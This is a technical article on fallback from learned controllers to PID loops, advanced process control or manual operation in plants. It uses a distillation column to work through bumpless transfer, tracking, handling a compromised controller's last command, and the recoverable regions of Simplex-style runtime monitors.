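# Fallback to manual and conventional control when learned controllers are disabled

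## What a learned controller does and what can replace it

Fallback control is the arrangement that takes over a physical process when the usual controller fails or operators switch it off. In chemical plants, large buildings and data centres, the usual controller has long been conventional, meaning that engineers designed it, wrote down its rules and tuned it on the equipment. Some sites now use a learned controller for part of the work, and its rule for choosing actions comes from training on data or in simulation. The process keeps running when someone switches off a learned controller, and what can take over depends on which job that controller was doing. A heated distillation column shows most of the possibilities.

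### The column and its loops

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture, such as methanol and water, by boiling it. The mixture enters partway up a tall vessel, and steam heats the bottom. Methanol boils at a lower temperature than water, so it collects towards the top as vapour while the water runs down. A condenser turns the top vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called the reflux, flows back down the column and improves the separation. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) lists five flows that a person or a controller has to set: the reflux, the vapour boiled up from the bottom (through the heating), the vapour condensed at the top (through the cooling) and the two product flows.

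Some of these flows must control the pressure and the liquid level at each end of the column. Skogestad points out that even then, the column is unstable in practice. He likens it to a tank with light material above and heavy material below. The boundary between them, the tank's "level", drifts until methanol breaks through at the bottom or water at the top. A thermometer inside the column is a simple way to locate that boundary, so holding the temperature steady keeps the boundary in place.

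A feedback loop holds the temperature at its setpoint (the target value). A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint, and an actuator, here the steam valve, changes the process. The cycle then repeats with the new temperature. The US standards agency NIST describes this as a closed loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST contrasts it with an open loop, where established settings fix the output, and with manual mode, where people do all the controlling.

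Most industrial loops use a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u(t) = K [ e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt ]

Here e is the setpoint minus the measurement, u is the signal to the valve, and K, Tᵢ and T_d are tuning numbers. Suppose K is 5% of valve opening per degree, Tᵢ is ten minutes, and the column runs 2 degrees too cold. The proportional term opens the steam valve by 10% at once. If the error stays at 2 degrees for ten minutes, the integral term adds another 10%. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Many loops leave it out and are called PI loops.

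The proportional controllers of the 1920s settled slightly off target, so someone had to correct the valve's base position by hand until the integral term, or "automatic reset," did it instead (Skogestad, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, 2023). The integral term sets this base position from the accumulated error. If a loop has been idle for a month, the stored value may be wrong.

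Within one plant, such loops usually run on a distributed control system (DCS). Local controllers each control part of the process, a supervisory computer sends them setpoints, and operators monitor the process and intervene through screens. Pipelines, water networks and other dispersed equipment use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) instead. A control centre polls the remote sites at intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, while a small controller at each site operates the pumps and valves.

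### Sending setpoints or moving valves

Control engineers stack these functions in layers. At the bottom, PID loops keep the process from drifting. A supervisory layer above them adjusts their setpoints, often by advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to plan its moves. Some plants add an economic optimiser on top. Skogestad writes that the setpoints of the bottom layer "are either constant or come from the layers above". Fallback can therefore be easy, because the bottom layer can run on constant setpoints when the layers above are disabled.

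The layers also run at different speeds. Skogestad recommends that an upper layer respond four to ten times more slowly than the one beneath it. A simple loop covers 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98.2%, of the distance to a new setpoint in four of its time constants. It has therefore practically settled before the next instruction arrives, and it runs without input from the upper layer until then.

A learned controller can go into either layer. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set out as a search for a policy, a rule that maps the state of the process to an action, with the lowest expected total cost:

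minimise E [ Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

For the column, x would hold temperatures, levels and compositions, u the chosen action, and φ a cost such as distance from target plus steam used. Bloor and colleagues treat setpoint scheduling and regulatory control (the bottom layer) as separate applications, and note that much of the regulatory work keeps the PID controller and uses learning to tune it or to build around it. Engineers want the bottom layer to be stable and to settle exactly on its setpoint, but Bloor and colleagues warn that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee either.

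Suppose the learned controller on the column is supervisory. Every few minutes it picks a temperature setpoint, and a PID loop adjusts the steam valve to reach it. If the learned controller is switched off, the loop keeps holding the last setpoint, or one an operator enters. Product quality or steam use may suffer, but the boundary inside the column stays in place. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of arrangement for cooling plants in commercial buildings, with the building's own rule-based sequence ready to resume choosing the setpoints.

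The surviving loop also makes the process easier to control for whoever takes over from the upper layer. In *Control Configuration Selection for Distillation Columns Under Temperature Control*, Wolff and Skogestad modelled a 41-tray column and calculated its relative gain, a measure of how strongly the controls for the two products interfere with each other (1 means no two-way interference). The relative gain was 35.5 when reflux and heating were adjusted directly, and about 1 when a well-chosen temperature loop adjusted the reflux. The loop also made the bottom product much less sensitive to a disturbance in the feed. They write that such a loop lets operators run the column when the compositions are not under automatic control. This was a simulation of one column, but the mechanism should apply more widely.

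If the learned controller moves the steam valve directly, switching it off leaves the valve where it was or sends it to a preset position. Nothing then corrects the heating when the feed changes, and the boundary starts to drift. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a working PID loop configured for the same valve. But direct learned control is attractive where conventional loops have performed poorly, so a working loop may not be available. At one butadiene column in Japan, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff had tried and failed to automate two valves by DCS and APC, and operators worked them by hand until a learned controller took over. In a case like that, "going back to the DCS" may mean that an operator adjusts the valves from a screen.

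A learned controller can be of both kinds. The one that Luo and colleagues built also switched equipment on and off. A plant can therefore have a working loop under some of a learned controller's outputs and none under others, so each output has to be checked separately.

### The replacements, in order

NIST advises that operational technology (OT) systems degrade gracefully, first from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators are more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation. For a plant with a learned controller, the sequence has five steps, each with different requirements.

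| Replacement | People | Instruments | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | An operator to supervise; engineers to keep the process model current | Most of the plant's sensors, sometimes including composition analysers | A link between the APC computer and the DCS |
| PID loops or fixed rules | An operator to watch and choose setpoints | A reliable sensor and a working actuator for each loop | Local links between sensor, controller and actuator |
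| Manual control from the control room | Enough practised operators to make every adjustment in time | Truthful screens; actuators that accept remote commands | The plant's control network |
| Manual control at the equipment | Staff at the valves and pumps, and someone to coordinate them | Gauges, handwheels and physical switches | Voice contact, by radio or telephone |
| Safe shutdown | Few for an automatic trip; many more for the restart | Safety sensors, shut-off valves, relief devices | The safety system's own wiring |

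Advanced process control (APC) is the nearest substitute for a supervisory learned controller because it also sends setpoints to PID loops. The common form, model-predictive control, forecasts the process and chooses moves that keep it near target without abrupt valve changes. Many sites have never had it. It became common in refineries and petrochemical plants by the end of the 1980s and spread more slowly elsewhere, as Skogestad recounts. Where it exists, it may share servers and data with the learned controller, in which case one failure can disable both.

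PID loops need much less and can run for long stretches on constant setpoints with no connection beyond the plant. Because everything else depends on this layer, Skogestad advises designers to keep unreliable measurements and valves likely to hit their limits out of it. In buildings, the equivalent is often a written sequence of rules that determines which chillers run and at what temperatures.

In manual control from the control room, an operator takes over the learned controller's decisions but still uses the sensors, screens and powered valves. If the column's level and pressure loops still work, the operator may only have to set reflux and heating. Even then, the work needs frequent attention: operators at the Japanese column used to adjust their two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Early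 process plants had one operator for each valve, which soon proved impractical, and modern plants are staffed on the assumption that most loops run automatically. Some processes also change too fast for any person to control reliably.

At the equipment, people turn valves by hand and read mechanical gauges. The advantage is that none of this passes through the digital system. NIST notes that it takes time and labour, including travel to remote sites. It also requires that the handwheels and gauges are still there. Even a skilled crew cannot manually operate a valve that has only an electronic positioner and no handwheel.

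Shutdown comes last because it stops production. On the column, it would typically mean cutting steam and feed while cooling continues, with a relief valve that opens mechanically if pressure still climbs. A separate safety system can do much of this on its own, but NIST warns that some plants combine control and safety functions, which could give a sophisticated attacker access to both. Shutdown is also only "safe" for the equipment. Stopping a synthetic rubber plant loses money, but stopping a water works or a hospital's cooling plant can hurt people.

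A plant does not always move down this list one step at a time. If an optimiser crashes, the plant moves down only one step, but if an intruder gets into the control network, operators may have to go straight from APC to handwheels, because every option in between relies on screens and controllers they can no longer trust.

### Four reasons for switching it off

How far down the list of fallbacks a plant has to go depends largely on why the learned controller is being disabled. The reason affects how much warning operators get and what information they can still trust.

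*Compromise* means that an attacker has altered the controller, its data or the software around it, and there may be no warning. The incidents NIST lists include false information sent to operators, either to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke wrong actions. The last commands, the measurements and any stored setpoints from which the fallback would start are therefore all suspect. Operators can then trust a pressure gauge bolted to the column more than the control-room display.

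*Faults* range from crashed software to a sticking valve. A crash is abrupt, usually obvious, and leaves the measurements sound. A bad sensor is worse, since the PID loop that takes over may use the same one. Luo and colleagues observed temperature sensors in a cooling plant drift out of calibration, then jump when recalibrated. Their learned controller came to compensate for some of the error, but that correction disappears when the controller is disabled, and the conventional loop then acts on the uncorrected reading.

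*Out-of-distribution conditions* are conditions unlike those in the training data, such as an unfamiliar feed or exceptional weather. In these conditions, a learned controller can issue commands that look reasonable but are wrong, even when the instruments are accurate. The change may build over weeks, which should give ample warning if someone is checking for it, but checking only a model's prediction accuracy can mislead. Luo and colleagues trained models on historical data from a rule-based controller that had left many settings unchanged. The models predicted well, but their predictions often did not depend on the settings, so their accuracy was little guide to what would happen once a learned controller began to change them. The team had to test separately how the predictions responded to each setting. The fallback may handle unfamiliar conditions no better, because it was also tuned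 under ordinary ones.

*Lost service* is the simplest of the four. The vendor's cloud goes down, or the network link breaks. If commands normally arrive every five minutes, one or two missed messages are enough to detect the loss. In an accidental outage, the last command was right when it was sent and becomes outdated as fast as the process changes, while the plant's own measurements remain good. If operators cut the link themselves because of an attack elsewhere in the company, they may be able to choose when to do it, but they can no longer assume the measurements are correct.

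In the first minutes, operators may not know which of these has happened, because a frozen display could equally mean a crash, a dead link or an intrusion. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, warns that where AI acts directly on the process, problems can also escalate before operators notice them. Operators may therefore have to choose a replacement before they know the cause.

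A successful fallback depends on whether control can pass to a conventional loop without upsetting the process, whether operators can still run the plant after years in which automation ran it for them, and whether the plant remains operable if the AI service disappears during an attack, when the network and screens may also be unreliable.

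## How control passes to a conventional loop without a jump

When someone switches off a learned controller that moves the steam valve directly, the conventional loop that replaces it usually starts from the wrong valve position unless it has been prepared. A bumpless transfer is a change of controller that causes no sudden jump in the signal sent to the actuator. Engineers had methods for this long before plants used neural networks, and most control software includes at least one. The common methods start the new loop from the last signal the old controller sent, which is a good choice after a crash but may be dangerous after an attack.

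### The stale integral term

A PI loop on the column's steam valve calculates

u = Kp·e + I

with e and u as before, Kp for the proportional gain, and I for the integral term, which changes at the rate (Kp/Tᵢ)·e while the loop is in service.

Suppose the learned controller is holding the steam valve 62% open. The setpoint is 150 °C, the thermometer reads 149 °C, and Kp is 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree. The PI loop last ran a month ago, when the column had less feed and needed less steam, and its integral term is still 40%. If an operator switches over now, the loop calculates 2 × 1 + 40 = 42%. The valve immediately closes by 20 percentage points, although the column is slightly too cold and needs a little more steam.

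The loop will eventually correct the mistake, but only after the column has gone off target. With an integral time Tᵢ of ten minutes, the integral term rises by 0.2 points a minute for each degree of error. Recovering 20 points therefore takes 100 degree-minutes of error, for example 5 degrees too cold for 20 minutes. Meanwhile the boundary inside the column sinks, and methanol may reach the bottom product.

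Leaving the integral term running while the loop is idle can be worse. The learned controller might hold the column one degree below the setpoint to save steam. The idle loop then keeps adding up an error it cannot correct, so its output rises 12 points an hour and reaches 100% in just under five hours. Engineers call this windup. Switching to the loop at that point would open the steam valve fully.

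### Matching the loop to the valve

The usual remedy is tracking, which continuously adjusts the idle loop's integral term so that its output matches the signal now reaching the valve. The simplest version works backwards from that signal, and so engineers call it back-calculation. On every cycle, the idle loop does the following:

1. It reads the signal going to the valve, 62%.
2. It calculates its own proportional term from the present error, 2 × 1 = 2.
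3. It sets the integral term to the difference, 60.

At the switch, the loop calculates 2 + 60 = 62%, and the valve stays where it is. The one-degree error then raises the signal by 0.2 points a minute, which is gentle and in the right direction.

McMillan's column for the International Society of Automation, *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the same rule as b = mo − Kc·e, where b is the starting bias, mo the manual output, Kc the gain and e the error. Simulation software has it built in. In MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer*, for example, the user connects the active controller's output to a tracking port on the idle PID block. Koios, a vendor of learned controllers, also recommends it. Its documentation page *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tells customers to make the fallback loop track the learned controller's output whenever the learned controller is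 active.

Many products move the integral term towards the right value gradually:

dI/dt = (Kp/Tᵢ)·e + (1/Tₜ)·(u_valve − u)

Tₜ sets how fast the idle loop's output catches up with the valve signal. With Tₜ at one minute and a lasting error of one degree, the idle output settles a negligible 0.2 points above the valve signal.

Before it takes over, the conventional loop should copy the signal that reaches the valve, after any limits, because a learned controller may output 110% when the limit is 100%. The loop should read this signal from the plant's own control system. If it copies the incoming message instead, and a cloud link fails and the software substitutes zero for the missing value, the loop will start with the valve shut.

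An idle loop does not have to track all the time. *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (Herbst, 2021) describes two ways to prepare a controller. It can run in the background until its stored values settle, or those values can be calculated from the current measurement and output at the moment of switching. The calculation suits a controller that has just restarted and has not had time to settle.

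#### The incremental form

Another solution is to give the loop no separate integral term. An incremental controller calculates only the change in the signal and adds it to the previous signal:

Δu = Kp·(e_now − e_before) + (Kp/Tᵢ)·e_now·Δt

u_new = u_last + Δu

The loop now starts from the last valve signal, so if u_last is the 62% already applied, it starts at 62%. This can still go wrong in two ways. If the loop stores its own last output instead of the applied one, that value goes out of date while another controller drives the valve, as with any other loop. If the software fills in zero for the missing previous error, the first step includes a false one-degree change in the error and moves the valve by 2 percentage points.

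Herbst (2019), in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, tested the incremental form of active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) on a simulated power converter that turned 400 volts into 250, with noise added to the measured voltage. ADRC estimates the combined effect of everything its simple process model leaves out and cancels it as a single disturbance.

In one test, Herbst switched from manual control to ADRC twice while the voltage was steady. He started the estimator before the controller the first time and started both together the second time, and neither switch caused a bump. In another test, he switched from manual control to an incremental PI loop, then to incremental ADRC and back. All three transfers were smooth, including one made while the voltage was changing. The PI and ADRC controllers added their changes to the same stored signal, so neither held an old output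 of its own that could cause a jump when it took over.

The remaining tests covered a limit on how fast the signal could change and changes of tuning while the controller was running. The limit slowed the response without making it unstable. Tuning changes can also cause jumps. On the column, raising Kp from 2 to 3 with an error of one degree moves the valve by one point unless the integral term, I, drops by the same amount. Herbst's adjustments avoided such jumps when the voltage was at its target.

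His instructions assume that the process is steady and on target, and a plant that has just lost its controller may be neither. The transfer during a voltage change is therefore the most relevant result, but it is a single simulated example. Both controllers were also conventional, with stored values he could read and set.

#### Moving the setpoint or ramping the output

With setpoint tracking, the idle loop's setpoint follows the measurement. On the column, the setpoint becomes 149 °C, the error becomes zero and the integral term becomes 62. After the switch, the valve stays still until the temperature moves or someone enters a new setpoint. Many engineers consider setpoint tracking part of the definition of a bumpless transfer. Brian Hrankowsky, whose question McMillan was answering, estimated that 99% of the people at his plants used the term that way. McMillan disagrees. He says a transfer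 should be smooth whatever the setpoint, and that setpoint tracking is an option to choose according to the process.

The drawback is that the loop loses its original setpoint. If the learned controller had let the column's temperature drift to 146 °C, the conventional loop would hold it there, and its display would show no error. Someone who knows the correct setpoint has to restore it.

Ramping leaves the idle loop's memory alone and blends the two signals over a fixed period:

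u = (1 − a)·u_old + a·u_new, with a rising from 0 to 1

Over a ten-minute ramp, the unprepared loop in the example would move the valve from 62% towards 42% at about 2 percentage points a minute, less any correction the loop makes as the column cools. This avoids a jump, but the valve still moves the wrong way, so ramping works best in addition to tracking. Ramping also needs a value for u_old throughout. If the learned controller has crashed, the last applied signal must be used instead.

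When the valve's speed is limited, the controller's integral term can change faster than the valve can move. McMillan recommends external reset feedback, which prevents this by feeding the actual, limited signal back into the integral calculation.

### When matching the output is not enough

Back-calculation works for a PI loop because the loop stores only one number. A controller with several inputs, several outputs and a longer memory can produce the same valve signal from many combinations of stored values. Most of those combinations will make the signal move a moment later.

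One of the main ways to avoid a jump is Raymond Hanus's conditioning technique. Kinnaert, Hanus and Henrotte (1987) present it as a general treatment of any mismatch between a controller's output and the signal the process receives, and describe it for nonlinear controllers with many inputs and outputs. The method finds the setpoint that would have made the controller produce the signal the process received, which Hanus called the realizable reference. The controller then updates its memory as if that had been the setpoint.

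On the column, the stale loop calculates 42% while the valve receives 62%. At 2 points per degree, the 20-point gap equals 10 degrees, which added to the 150 °C setpoint gives a realizable reference of 160 °C. The idle loop updates its integral term with an error of 160 − 149 = 11 degrees. The term rises by 2.2 points a minute at first and gets close to 62 after about half an hour. If the operator switches then, the loop calculates 62 + 2 = 64%. The 2-point step is deliberate. A settled loop would make the same step if its setpoint moved from 149 to 150 °C, and the step brings the column back to target sooner than starting at exactly 62% would.

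In *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996) found conditioning the most suitable protection against windup in ordinary PID applications, except where the actuator's limits are very tight. They added an adjustable parameter for those cases. In *Projection-Based Anti-Windup for Multivariable Control with Heat Pump Application*, Schwerdtner, Bortoff and colleagues (2019) addressed a related problem in equipment with several actuators. When one actuator reaches its limit, the original targets may no longer be achievable together, so their method first replaces them with targets that can be achieved together.

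Conditioning does not specify how strongly to correct the idle controller. A strong correction makes its output match closely, but Yamé and Kinnaert point out that some controllers have unstable zeros, a feature of their dynamics that limits how strong the correction can be. The correction may also have to feed the idle controller an artificial error far from the real one to produce the right output. When the controller receives the real error at the switch, its output can jump.

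Turner and Walker's linear quadratic bumpless transfer (2000) treats this as a compromise between two mismatches and minimises

J = ½ ∫ [ (u − u_valve)ᵀ Wᵤ (u − u_valve) + (α − e)ᵀ Wₑ (α − e) ] dt

where u is the idle controller's output and α is the artificial error that drives it. The first part penalises a difference in output, and the second penalises a difference between the artificial error and the real one. The weights Wᵤ and Wₑ set the balance. For a linear controller, the solution is a fixed set of gains that an engineer can calculate in advance. It needs a model of the controller but none of the plant, which is convenient when the plant has changed since anyone last modelled it.

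Cheong and Safonov, in *Improved Bumpless Transfer with Slow-fast Controller Decomposition* (2009), address the moments just after the switch, when a signal that was continuous at the switch can still change sharply a hundredth of a second later, typically because of the derivative term. They split the incoming controller into a slow part, such as the integral term, and a fast part, such as the filtered derivative. At the switch, they set the fast part's memory to zero and choose the slow part's memory so that the total output equals the present signal, u. For a PI loop, which has no fast part, this reduces to the ordinary back-calculation, I = u − Kp·e.

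A simulation of slow-fast decomposition began with an unstable process under a PID controller that could not stabilise it, then switched after two seconds to one that could. With no preparation for the switch, the derivative term produced a very large spike. An older method that guaranteed only continuity removed the jump but left a sharp swing immediately afterwards, while slow-fast decomposition removed both. This test resembles an emergency fallback more closely than most in this literature, because the process was already diverging when the stabilising controller took over. The method requires the controller's slow part to have at least as many stored values as there are signals to match. If a controller has no slow part, the designer can add an artificial one that only supplies the starting offset.

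### Switches between learned controllers and PID

Much of the recent experimental work comes from tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. PID loops normally control the coils, and several teams have replaced some of those loops with neural networks on real hardware. A discharge lasts only seconds, so the timescales are much shorter than a distillation column's, but the handover problem is the same.

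Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained a policy that takes as input the errors in the plasma's current, horizontal position and vertical position, and sets six voltages. In more than ten discharges, the policy took over from the PID loops through a 10-millisecond "soft transition". In one of them, it ran from 300 to 950 milliseconds. Their plots of the first 100 milliseconds after the takeover show a smoother response than in a comparable discharge under PID. Their error figures cover only the period from 500 to 800 milliseconds, chosen to exclude the effects of the takeover, so the experiment shows that the switch worked but does not measure the size of any jump. The operators chose the control mode before each discharge and kept it fixed through the main phase, so nobody tested an unplanned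 return to PID. Guo and colleagues still write that the policy needs a fallback PID controller, because nothing in its training guarantees that it respects the machine's limits.

In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, a second team on the same machine (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) let a learned policy control the plasma's height for a set window, then switched back to the normal control system. On seven discharges, they compared the last 100 milliseconds of PID control with the first 100 milliseconds of learned control, and the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both. They did not score control after the switch back, which is the direction that matters for fallback. On the discharge they show in detail, the plasma moved a long way after the window ended, but they treat that movement as outside the test. The plasma current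 was already falling by then, which could explain the movement without any fault in the handover.

#### Several outputs at once

A learned controller often replaces many loops at once. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes such a case at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, where the standard system uses separate PID regulators for 18 shaping coils and the learned controller can override the whole scheme in the middle of a discharge. Tracking can let each loop start from its own present signal, but it does not ensure that the combination of signals is a sensible starting point.

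Guo and colleagues found that their policy drove one pair of coils harder than the PID scheme's planned values, used another pair less and left two further pairs almost unused. If 11 tracked loops took over from that arrangement, none of their outputs would jump at the switch, but all might then move towards their usual pattern and disturb one another.

The column has the same problem on a smaller scale because reflux and heating interfere strongly with each other, as Wolff and Skogestad calculated. If a learned controller has been coordinating the two, releasing both conventional loops at once could make each disturb the other. An operator might do better to close the temperature loop first and let it settle before releasing the reflux.

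#### Slow updates

A learned controller may issue a command every five minutes, while the PI loop runs every second. If the learned controller moves the valve directly, the process may still be responding to the latest command when the switch comes. Tracking gives the loop the right valve position, but the temperature is still about to change in a way that the loop's stored error does not yet reflect. If the timing can be chosen, it is better to switch just before the next command is due, when the effects of the last one have mostly died away.

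If the learned controller only sends setpoints, the PI loop keeps running and its integral term stays current, but the setpoint can still jump. If the learned controller had set 150 °C and the plant's written rules specify 147 °C, the sudden 3-degree change moves the valve by 6 points through the proportional term. Starting from the old setpoint and moving it by half a degree a minute spreads the change over six minutes. Google built a smooth failover for its data-centre cooling, which also falls back to a set of rules.

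Very fast loops can stay on conventional control throughout, which avoids a handover in either direction. Guo and colleagues kept the plasma's fast vertical stabilisation on PID because their neural network could not run quickly enough for it.

#### Returning control to the learned controller

When control returns to a learned policy after a false alarm or a repair, tracking may be impossible because many policies have no memory. They calculate each action from the current measurements alone, so there is no integral term to adjust, and the first command can differ from the present signal by any amount. The simple solution is to blend gradually from the old signal to the new one. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes this method at the TCV tokamak in Switzerland, where a neural network supplies targets to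 conventional coil controllers. The targets changed linearly from pre-programmed values to the network's over 25 milliseconds.

Koios describes another approach, in which the policy receives the current valve signal as an input and learns during training to continue from it. This is plausible, but unlike back-calculation it does not guarantee that the first command will match the current signal, particularly if the fallback loop has left the valve at a position that was rare in training. A designer can limit any jump more reliably by having the policy output changes to the signal, as an incremental PI loop does, and capping the size of each change.

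Other policies do have a memory, either a window of recent measurements or the internal state of a recurrent network. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that conventional controllers with memory need past measurements, past control signals and the relevant setpoints before they take over. If the controller has an integral term and the measurement stays constant while the memory fills, its output will come to equal the signal already applied. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a more exact method, which searches at the switch for the starting state that makes the incoming controller's hypothetical past inputs and outputs fit the real ones as closely as possible.

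Both methods rely on equations that a recurrent network does not provide in as convenient a form. The practical equivalent is to run the network in the background on live measurements and the signals the fallback loop is sending, compare its proposed signals with those of the loop, and switch to it only when they agree. If an attack caused the fallback, the false data must also clear the network's memory before the switch. A policy with a window of 24 five-minute steps needs two hours of clean data.

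#### Leaving the PID loop in charge

Some recent work avoids switching controllers by keeping the PID loop in service throughout. One method that Bloor and colleagues survey trains a tuner on many simulated processes so that it can quickly set up a PID controller on a new one. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and uses learning only offline. In tests on a simulated industrial process, an ordinary PID controller held its target but had a high running cost, and its total reward was −291.56. A learned agent found better operating settings. The PID controller that used them performed as well as the best agent, which scored −204.92, and avoided the outright failures that learned agents occasionally had.

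If the learned part of such a plant stops running, the valve does not jump, because the loop and its integral term keep running. The operating settings may still go out of date, and an attacker who can alter them can still do harm, but the plant does not depend on a smooth handover during an emergency. This design is less flexible, since a PID loop with well-chosen settings cannot coordinate many actuators the way the tokamak policies do.

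### When an attacker chose the last command

Tracking copies the last command, which may be an attacker's if the learned controller was compromised. Suppose the column has settled at 150 °C with the valve at 62%. The error is zero, so a PI loop controlling the valve would have an integral term of 62%. An attacker then takes over the learned controller and drives the valve to 85%. By the time operators switch to the PI loop, the column is at 158 °C.

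The error is now −8 degrees and the proportional term is −16. To match the valve at 85%, tracking sets the integral term to 101. The transfer is smooth, but the loop continues to overheat the column. The integral term falls at first by only 1.6 points a minute (2 ÷ 10 × 8). If the temperature keeps rising, the proportional term closes the valve by a further 2 points per degree, but the excess in the integral term remains. The integral term returns to 62 only after the column has accumulated 195 degree-minutes above its setpoint, which takes more than 24 minutes at 158 °C.

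The alternative is to load the last trusted integral term, 62. The loop then calculates 62 − 16 = 46%, and the valve closes by 39 points at once. This is a bad transfer by the usual definition, but a healthy PI loop would respond the same way to a column that was 8 degrees too hot.

| Starting point for the loop | Setpoint | Integral term | First valve signal | Jump | Degree-minutes above setpoint before I is back at 62 |
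|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last command, by tracking | 150 °C | 101 | 85% | None | 195 |
| Last command, with setpoint tracking | 158 °C | 85 | 85% | None | Does not return until someone restores the setpoint |
| Tracking, with I capped at 75 | 150 °C | 75 | 59% | −26 points | 65 |
| Last trusted valve signal | 150 °C | 78 | 62% | −23 points | 80 |
| Last trusted integral term | 150 °C | 62 | 46% | −39 points | 0 |

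Setpoint tracking is the worst choice here because it adopts 158 °C as the new target, and the conventional loop then works to keep the column in the state the attacker created. Plants that use setpoint tracking routinely for convenience should be able to turn it off for this kind of switch. The incremental form offers no protection either, because it starts from the 85% output already applied.

The jump is the better choice when the present valve position is doing damage faster than a sudden change would. On the column, this could be the case when pressure is close to the relief valve's setting or water is about to reach the top product. McMillan describes plants that deliberately make sudden moves in normal operation, using the proportional step from a setpoint change to reach a new target sooner, but he adds that this works only if other systems can tolerate a large, abrupt change in the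 controller's output. Cutting the steam by 39 points may upset other users of the same steam supply. It also reduces the rising vapour that keeps liquid on the column's trays, and if too much of that liquid falls through, the column separates less well for some time.

A jump may also trigger automatic protection. During one TCV discharge, the control system of Wang and colleagues began an intentional early shutdown and reduced the plasma current quickly. The machine's protection system classified the rapid change as a loss of control and disabled hardware, which caused a real loss of control. Operators who might need a deliberate jump should find out beforehand which trips respond to a fast change in steam flow or pressure. If any do, a ramp is safer. At 10 percentage points a minute, the valve would go from 85% to 46% in about four minutes, still far sooner than with a tracked loop.

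The trusted value is right only for the conditions in which it was saved. If the feed has since risen by a fifth, the column may need about 74% rather than 62%, and loading the old value would leave it short of heat. Saving the ratio of steam to feed helps with that. An attacker may also have shifted the valve slowly for days before anyone noticed, so a value saved an hour ago may already be contaminated. A value from last month is less likely to be contaminated but also less relevant. The value has to be stored where the learned controller and its network cannot overwrite it.

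Both starting points also depend on the thermometer. If the column is at 150 °C but the attacker has falsified the reading to show 158 °C, loading the trusted integral term still sets the steam valve to 46%, which is 16 points too low. Operators should compare the reading with a local gauge before they close the loop. If they cannot, setting the valve to 62% by hand and watching the column directly is safer, since automatic control would act on the false reading.

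A cap on the tracked integral term is useful because it works even if nobody has diagnosed the cause. Suppose the integral term has stayed between 50 and 75 in a year of normal running, and the cap is set at 75. A tracked value of 60 passes through unchanged, so the transfer after an ordinary crash is still smooth. The attacker's 101 is cut to 75, and the valve drops to 59%. The cap does harm when an unusual value is genuine, for example when exceptionally heavy feed needs the valve at 85%. Operators then need a way to lift the cap that the compromised controller cannot use.

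## Whether the conventional loop can hold the plant after the switch

Even after a smooth transfer, the conventional loop starts at the operating point the learned controller set. Suppose the learned controller had raised the column's feed by half to make more product, so that the steam valve, normally 62% open, is 93% open when the PI loop takes over. If the feed then rises by another 10%, the column needs a valve opening of about 102%. The valve opens fully, but the column still cools and methanol starts to reach the bottom product. The learned controller might have prevented this by also reducing the feed, which the PI loop can't do because it moves only the steam valve.

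At a gain of 2 percentage points per degree, a loop that starts with the valve 62% open can respond in proportion to errors of up to 19 degrees before the valve is fully open, but a loop that starts at 93% can do so only up to 3.5 degrees. *Learning When to Act* (2026) addresses this by switching to the backup controller while the error is still too small to drive the actuator to its limit, so the backup starts with its full authority.

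### How far out a fallback can recover

The recoverable region of a fallback is the limited set of states from which it can bring the process back without breaking a safety limit on the way. A common design, the Simplex architecture, pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback and a monitor that switches to the fallback before the process leaves this region.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) explains the idea with a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. The rover needs v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with deceleration a. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s and 8 metres from 4 m/s. A rover moving at 4 m/s towards a wall 5 metres away has not hit anything yet, but the fallback can no longer prevent a collision.

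The same thing can happen more slowly on the column. Suppose a temperature deviation grows by 8% a minute if nothing corrects it, and the steam valve at its limit can remove at most 0.4 degrees a minute. The largest deviation from which the fallback can recover is then just under

0.4 / 0.08 = 5 degrees

At 6 degrees, the deviation grows by 0.48 degrees a minute and the valve removes only 0.4. If the column's safety limit is 8 degrees, a deviation between 5 and 8 is within the limit, but the fallback cannot stop it from growing. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, derives the same condition for load control in mobile networks and writes that engineers often confuse the safe region with the recoverable region.

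The switch has to come earlier still, because it takes time to notice a problem and act on it. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes the column the wrong way as hard as the valve allows, which adds 0.4 degrees a minute to the 8% growth. Detection and switching then have to begin by 4.3 degrees if they take one minute, or by 2.9 degrees if they take three. A column that started on target reaches the 5-degree limit after nine minutes, so an operator who needs longer than that cannot be the only safeguard.

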